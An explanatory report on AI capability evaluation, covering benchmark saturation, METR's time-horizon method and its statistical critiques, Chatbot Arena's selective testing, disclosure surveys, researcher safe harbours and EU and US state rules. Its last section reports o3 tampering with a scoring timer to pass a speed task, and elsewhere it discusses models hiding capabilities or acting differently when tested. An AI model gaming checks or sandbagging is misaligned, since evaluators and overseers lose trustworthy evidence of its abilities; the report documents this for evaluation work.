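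The index also does not establish which leading model is best. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored an estimated 154.0 and GPT-5.2 an estimated 152.0, but their uncertainty intervals largely overlapped.

### Real progress and failed measurement

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself. If models reach the ceiling of a valid test, they may have learned to do what its makers wanted, which is progress. Saturation becomes a problem when similar scores hide differences between models, such as how well they handle unfamiliar inputs.

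The case for real progress is strongest as an explanation of why scores rose. A small test can make equally good models look different, or different ones look alike, but its size can't account for a whole generation of models going from 7% to 99%. Errors in the answer key usually lower good models' scores. The remaining explanations are better models, better ways of running them, and training on the test. To separate these for GSM8K, researchers wrote new problems, and the leading models did about as well on them as on the originals. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Both measures depend on tests and rise with newer models, so their agreement is only moderately strong evidence, but it would be surprising if the gains came mostly from memorised answers.

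The argument that saturated benchmarks fail as measurements is strongest for today's best models. Vendrow and colleagues argue that if everyone abandons a test at 95%, developers have little reason to fix their models' last few errors, which may matter most to a hospital or a bank. Saturation also makes small leads meaningless. Coding models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, but Claude Opus 5 led the second-placed model on SWE-bench Verified by only three of the test's 500 problems, dozens of which are faulty.

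## When a test can no longer rule out a dangerous ability

Saturation causes a different problem when a developer uses a test to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies under which they justify a release partly by arguing that the model's abilities fall short of some dangerous level. A hard test can support this argument if it covers something a dangerous model would have to be able to do. For example, a model that could run a research programme alone for months could presumably finish a well-defined eight-hour programming task. If a model keeps failing such tasks after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't run the programme.

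A model may finish every eight-hour task in a test and still lack the dangerous ability, because it can't choose a good research question or notice that a project is going nowhere. A top score therefore removes the developer's evidence that the ability is absent without showing that it is present.

The argument from failure always had gaps. The testers may have prompted the model poorly. The order of difficulty also differs between models and people, so a model might fail a task that looks easy and still manage the dangerous one. But for several years the best models failed so many long tasks that these gaps hardly mattered.

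### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known test of this kind comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This measure expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, based on how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

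METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long.

METR then runs the model six times on each task. A program scores the results, and people review any runs in which the model may have cheated. Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's probability of success, p, from the length of the task, t:

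log[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects how capable the model is, and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half, is 2^(α/β).

Suppose β is 0.6 and a model's 50% horizon is two hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model would be only 24 minutes. The curve predicts that the model will succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks, so the 50% horizon is not a limit on what it can do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. A safety argument that relies on the 50% horizon therefore needs a wide margin.

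People often misread the number in other ways. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, which is usually much less. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

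The human times also come from people new to the task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to take a measurement, including time to repair broken tasks and check for cheating. Some outside testers have had less time than that before a release.

### Running out of hard tasks

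In January 2026, METR increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the trend became steeper. Since 2023, the longest horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so neither figure is simply wrong.

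The table shows how the estimates changed and how uncertain they were. The last column is the top of the 95% interval divided by the bottom.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | 95% interval, new tasks | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
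| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR added the model to its chart on 20 February 2026. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that keeps the curve from taking extreme shapes. The estimate of about 12 hours dates from just after that correction. The other rows are METR's January figures, which predate it.

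The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model failed too rarely. Tasks on which a model succeeds about half the time are the most useful for locating the 50% point. The suite has 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on those 98% of the time, so they barely help determine whether its horizon is 10 hours or 50. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

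The top of the interval is also an extrapolation. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so 66 hours is more than twice as long as any task METR had given the model. A developer who wanted to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't complete a week's work would have had almost no data to support the claim. The bottom of the interval was still useful, because it showed that the model could do quite long tasks.

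On 8 May METR added an early estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Mythos Preview was the last model on that version of the chart. METR had published no time horizons for some other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. It attributes such gaps to its limited capacity, so they don't prove that those models were too capable to measure.

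### Longer tasks and tests of judgment

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concerns abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two additions, a set of tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and a set of open-ended tasks that require judgment.

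The trend continued on the longer tasks. According to news coverage summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months or so, which is about 110 days. On the January tasks, METR had found a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The new figure falls between these two, so it isn't a sign of a sudden acceleration.

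Models did much worse on the judgment tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the results and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These failures are now some of the best public evidence that an important ability is missing, because a system that automated AI research would have to judge which experiments are worth running. But this evidence may not last. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, though the bar was apparently lower than what METR would find useful. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. There are also only a few judgment tasks, and people have to score them, so METR can't fit a curve to them as it does with hundreds of programming tasks, which makes it hard to estimate how fast models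 are improving. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

METR's measurements of programming ability have also become less certain, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. For the longest tasks, the scale is partly guesswork. If METR's experts estimate that a task takes 40 hours and it really takes 20, a model that solves it will appear twice as capable as it is.

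### What the statisticians changed

Two analyses from autumn 2026 tested how much the horizons depend on METR's assumptions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data.

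They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes people, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. In that range, a 20-minute task is about as hard for a model as a five-minute one. A model can therefore move from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same on METR's chart.

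To check their version, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on the others. It did better than the standard method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the most capable models, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

The analysis also shows that repeated runs add less information than they seem to, so testers can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by rerunning the few they have. When a model tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. Under METR's fitted curve, this would have happened only about 60% of the time if the runs had been independent.

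Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. The fitting does not use the models' release dates, so nothing in the method forces the horizons to rise smoothly over time. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than about 30 hours should follow the same pattern as shorter ones. If difficulty levels off again between, say, 50 and 500 hours, a small improvement could take a model from a week's work to several months' work, and a safety argument that relies on a margin of a few doublings would fail. If difficulty rises more steeply instead, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

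*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the other half of the method, the human times. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. Carrying this uncertainty through to the results widened the intervals by 14%. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task that several people failed look easier than it was. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

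The problem is larger if the human times are all wrong in the same direction. People work at very different speeds. If METR's workers as a group were slow or fast by as much as individuals differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying every human time by the same number raises every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, and asks METR for the data to check. If it did, the long tasks are longer than METR thinks, and the horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows.

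The trend is therefore much better established than the level. The trend is enough to show whether AI is improving quickly. But a safety threshold usually depends on the level, such as whether a model can do a month of research unaided, and the statistical uncertainty is greatest there.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and a program can check the answers. METR warns that most jobs aren't like this, and it has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

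Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. Faisal gives the resulting 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam finds that equally capable models have much longer horizons on METR's scale: 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours. He also finds that the gap has been growing.

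Naam took the longer horizons from estimates that other people had derived from Epoch AI's capability index, not from METR's measurements, and this adds further uncertainty. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the people in the comparison. An engineer who knows OpenAI's code well might spend 16 minutes on a change that would take a freelancer several hours, and METR's times are closer to the freelancer's. Still, the effect would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33, and OpenAI itself says its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam is probably right that people shouldn't take a week-long horizon to mean that a model can replace an employee for a week.

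His figures are mildly reassuring for safety, since they suggest that models still fail at a lot of real research work. Records of real work might replace the hard tests as evidence of what models can't do. But the companies hold those records, and outsiders have to rely on the summaries the companies choose to publish. An average over everyday tasks is also weak evidence about a particular dangerous one.

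### Is there a way to get the upper bound back?

Some evaluators doubt that any test can provide an upper bound on a model's abilities for much longer. Hard tests are becoming more expensive just as models are getting through them faster. If METR wanted to time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, it would need 3,200 hours of specialists' work, more than a year and a half for one person working full time, not counting failed attempts or the time spent designing the tasks. Few people can do such tasks, and few real projects of that length are self-contained enough to make a fair test.

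The test may also be obsolete by the time it is ready. Models had partly saturated MirrorCode, a test in which a model has to recreate an existing program, while Epoch AI and METR were still developing it. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recreated a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI thought would take an engineer weeks.

Developers who look for a harder test assume that the model lacks the dangerous ability and that the right test would show this. If models keep improving, at some point they will have the ability, and even a perfectly accurate test will not reassure the developer.

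Longer tasks are still worth building. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer ones, and METR had added some by November. These have extended the period in which the tests can rule out dangerous abilities, and they will be useful for tracking progress even after that period ends. But METR has had to rely on estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months, tasks four times as long add only about seven months.

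Another approach is to study how much a model helps people. Researchers give some participants access to the model and compare their work with that of a group without it. This is a more direct test of danger than a biology exam, because a model that scores well on the exam may add little for someone who can't handle laboratory equipment. If the people with the model do no better, the developer has some evidence that it isn't dangerous when they use it.

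The drawback of such a study is that it can take months. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, the time horizon of the best models roughly triples in six months, so the developer has already replaced the model by the time the study ends. METR's own 2025 study of programmers found no significant productivity gain from AI. By early 2026, METR considered the method less reliable and was looking at surveys and records of ordinary work instead.

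A developer can also concede that the model has the ability but argue that it is safe for other reasons. Filters may stop customers from using the ability, monitoring may catch a model that misuses it, or the model may not be inclined to cause harm. These arguments remain available when the next model is more capable, and for very capable models they may be the only ones left.

Claims that a model is safe because of its safeguards or inclinations are harder for outsiders to check than claims that it lacks a dangerous ability. Testers who fail to get past a filter can't rule out that another prompt would succeed, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Evaluators could once check a claim of inability by giving the model hard tasks through an API. Now they need to know how the filters work, what the monitors catch and how the model behaves with real customers.

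### What Anthropic did when its tests ran out

Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026. One threshold in its safety policy at the time was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic's tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of their range. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model met the threshold. They said it didn't, and Anthropic did not apply the stricter classification.

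The researchers probably knew more about the job than any benchmark could capture, and they had used the model in their own work. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it. Outsiders also had no way to repeat the survey, whereas they could, at least in principle, have repeated a benchmark.

A newer version of the policy, in force since July 2026, sets two conditions for this threshold that don't rely on a test score. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises them. Anthropic must observe or expect that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution is the cause, rather than, for example, more computing power.

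A rate of progress has no ceiling, so this measure can't saturate. But by the time anyone observes that progress has doubled, the ability has already had the effect that the policy was meant to anticipate, although the policy's word "expect" allows action sooner. Measuring "twice as fast" also requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, and the dispute over Epoch AI's index shows how hard it is to agree on one. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

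Something like this happened within months. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff worked with confidential company information. She did not take part in the assessment and read only what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

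## What developers publish, permit and must disclose

As with METR's assessment of Anthropic, most of what outsiders know about closed models comes from results that the developer chose or agreed to release. Selective release can mislead readers even when every published number is correct, as a dispute over a well-known AI leaderboard shows.

### The best of 27 tries

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators, LMArena, turn these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

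πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published score is the logarithm of this strength, scaled like a chess rating. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of their battles.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on about two million battles and found that some developers had tested many versions of a model anonymously, then published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten from January to March that year. The researchers saw no private tests by academic labs.

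To see how this can inflate a score, suppose that all 27 versions are equally good, with a true score of 1,200, and that the votes measure each one with a standard error of 10 points. Each version's measured score is then 1,200 plus a random error, and the developer publishes the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest of n scores is

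1,200 + 10 × n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below z. For 27 versions, n times the integral is 2.0, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,220. A single version has only a 2.6% chance of scoring at least 19.5 points too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is about 50%. The expected gain is 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

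Real versions differ in quality, so picking the one with the best score is partly useful. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured score will be about 28 points above the average. The developer has found a better model, but roughly half of that lead is luck, so its score is about 14 points too high.

LMArena argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that the luck in a chosen model's score fades as new users vote on the released version. If the score is 20 points too high when the developer picks the model, the error falls to 10 points after an equal number of new votes and to 2 points after nine times as many.

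LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is roughly what the formula predicts. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the top scorer among 50 equally good versions would be rated about 14 points too high before any new votes, or somewhat less if there were many ties. The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less reliable. The paper gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, and LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily.

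Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that can read images. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the result is no evidence that the copies differ. But the researchers' point was that a developer could publish the higher score and move up four places without improving its model.

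LMArena says it lets any developer test as many versions as its system can handle, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could test several at once. The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

LMArena promised to state the rule explicitly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. This would remove much of the luck, but developers could still keep the other scores private. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring this point. He argued that the hidden scores would help people judge how well a company builds models. Singh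 and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of versions the developer never releases. Readers need to know at least how many versions were tested to estimate how much luck contributed to a new score.

### Who gets the questions

Private testing also gives developers data. When a model answers through its developer's own API, the developer receives the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all prompts on Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, whose developers had released more than the weights, had together received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total. The researchers' figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is mostly about which models count as open.

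Old prompts are useful because people keep asking the same things. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, these two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9%, so the extra data did not make the model better in general.

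LMArena points out that another language model judged the ArenaHard answers, while people judge answers on Chatbot Arena. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps on similar questions, but it doesn't show how far a model would rise on the leaderboard or that any company has trained on the data for this purpose.

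### Surveys of what companies disclose

Developers' own reports can cover far more than a leaderboard's single number per model, including everything from training data to safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Seven companies wrote reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average.

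The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the questions concern testing:

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
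| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies publish many scores that outsiders can't reproduce. Wan and colleagues note that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could be used in a lawsuit. Some companies gave reasons for withholding information. Google, for example, said that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets when combined with other details.

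The Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by 17 points in 2025. The 2025 score is not directly comparable with the 2024 score, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, deliberately made some others stricter, and added low-scoring companies such as xAI. Of the nine companies scored in both years, eight lost an average of just under 6 points, and the ninth, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly. The 2024 increase is also hard to interpret, because companies could submit new information that year instead of being judged only on what they had already published.

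Some companies became more secretive, however. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and the company's score fell from 60 to 31.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders report. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the detail on each of seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the test properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

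This gap partly reflects how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside studies by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. An outside study of bias was therefore almost certain to score well on bias, while a developer's general report scored 0 on every topic it left out. The comparison shows that readers who want details on these topics will usually find them in outsiders' work, but not that outsiders are three times as thorough on the same task. It also leaves out dangerous abilities such as helping to build biological weapons.

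Outsiders can't find out some of what developers leave unpublished. They can test a model for bias through an API, but only the developer knows how many people labelled its data and what it paid them. Just 8% of the developers' reports included any information about this work. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, one developer said that companies leave out their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. The researchers interviewed only ten people, so these remarks suggest motives but don't show how common they are.

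### What the documents cannot show

Both surveys count what companies write. The Transparency Index gives a company credit for publishing the risk level at which it would hold back a model, even if the company later ignores that level. Reuel and colleagues checked whether a report described a test, without judging whether the test was any good.

Records can differ widely from practice, as they did at Chatbot Arena. LMArena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. They could find this only because they had data on the battles. Outsiders have no similar record of how a developer decides whether a model is safe to release.

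A company can also follow its stated practice and still give a false impression. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which a company appears safe by publishing measurements that have little to do with safety. For example, a company could list high scores on twenty safety tests that nearly every current model passes. The paper suggests asking for evidence of safer outcomes, checked by outsiders, instead of long lists of metrics.

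Surveys can also underrate companies, because a company may follow a good practice without writing about it. When the Index first asked companies for their own reports in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. They already had at least some of this information before the Index asked for it. A low score is therefore good evidence that outsiders know little about a company, but much weaker evidence that the company is careless.

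### Permission to test

Outsiders can check some published claims by testing the models, but a company's terms of use may forbid the methods they need. Terms commonly ban attempts to get around a model's safeguards or produce harmful content, and someone testing those safeguards has to try both. The company's monitoring may not distinguish this from a real attack. If the company then closes the account, the researcher may lose access to a closed model halfway through a study. Some researchers also fear that the company will sue them over their methods or findings.

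Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people for research done in good faith and under accepted rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects them from losing their accounts. To do so, the company could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a fair and open appeal. Researchers need both protections because a company that promises not to sue them could still cut off their access to the model.

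The risk is that criminals will call themselves researchers. Having a trusted body approve people in advance reduces this risk but makes testing harder for people without connections to such a body. Brundage and colleagues support a narrower version that would protect only those who follow established best practices, and would avoid a gap in liability.

Companies have granted some of this. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, although the limits remained unclear. The 2025 Transparency Index scored each company on whether it disclosed its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. IBM earned every point in the group of questions that includes this one, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. But a company gets the point for disclosing its policy, whether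 or not the policy protects researchers, and the question doesn't cover account bans. The index also reports that five companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how outside researchers could get free API credits, which make testing cheaper but don't change what the terms forbid.

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full proposal. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. Evaluators lose this protection if, for example, they deliberately disrupt the service or misuse users' data. Signatories also promise not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission, which would prevent one of the ways that test questions leak. These promises cover only evaluators whom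 the company has accepted under criteria it publishes, so a researcher who simply opens an account gains little from them.

### What the law requires

The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. When Wan and colleagues wrote in December 2025, seven of the 13 companies they covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the whole code. xAI had signed part of it, and the other five, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed none of it. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

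Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test their models for systemic (large-scale) risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a loophole, since few organisations can do this work and the company is the first to judge whether its efforts were reasonable.

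The code is more specific about what evaluators may see. Its examples of adequate access include activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also include logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its word probabilities. This is much more than API customers get, and some of it is white-box access. But these are only examples, so a company could offer much less and argue that it was enough for its model.

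Wan and colleagues say the AI Act requires little public disclosure from the developers of these models beyond a summary of their training data. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing more.

Three American states have passed their own laws. The table combines the main duties these laws impose, based on accounts by law firms and on The Payper's report *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

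| Law | In force | Reports of serious safety incidents | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |

All three require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage the most serious risks. California also requires them to describe how much they used outside evaluators, but they can comply by saying they used none. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. But to enforce this, the state must first discover that a statement is false, and neither California nor New York gives outside auditors the right to check.

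Illinois requires independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to need an audit, the first fine would be less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

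LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill that the legislature passed, lists rules on auditors' access to information among the bill's contents. Auditors check whether the company complies with its own framework, so they mainly need outside-the-box access, such as internal test reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They could do much of this work without examining the model's activations or running new tests on it.

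An Illinois audit could therefore reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it would be less likely to reveal that the test was too easy. A company that runs a saturated benchmark exactly as its framework describes has complied. Because companies write their own frameworks, how much the audits find will depend partly on how demanding the companies choose to make them.

Legislators also argued about who should be allowed to audit. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, who complained that an early version would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Later amendments set out who may audit and how auditors must protect company secrets. A representative of the industry group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This worry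 is reasonable if a company's framework commits it only to "appropriate" testing, though companies could reduce the problem by making more precise commitments.

*IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, says that auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the audit results, and the public will get a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The developer still hires the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

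## Reports by outside testers before release

AI companies currently let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) explains. Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models they cover. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, but the companies give it access and free use of their models.

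### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) examined whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched completed three more tasks than an early version. The testers thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get either company's model close to this ability without fine-tuning it. But the results depended heavily on the prompts and the software around the model.

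METR's later evaluations of OpenAI's models show how the conditions changed.

| | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 days | Three weeks | Not stated |
| Version | Earlier checkpoints | The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards |
| Model's reasoning | Outputs only | Written reasoning in some tests | Raw written reasoning |
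| Information from OpenAI | Some internal test results | All the key background METR asked for | Answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up the agent software |
| 50% time horizon | About 1.5 hours | About 2.25 hours | No reliable estimate |

OpenAI and METR list no access to activations or weights in any of the three.

According to OpenAI (2025), METR found that o3 was more capable than expected from past trends, and caught it cheating in about 1% of attempts. On a task to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 instead tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. A model that cheats might also hide what it can do. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but it wouldn't necessarily show there, and METR thought that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

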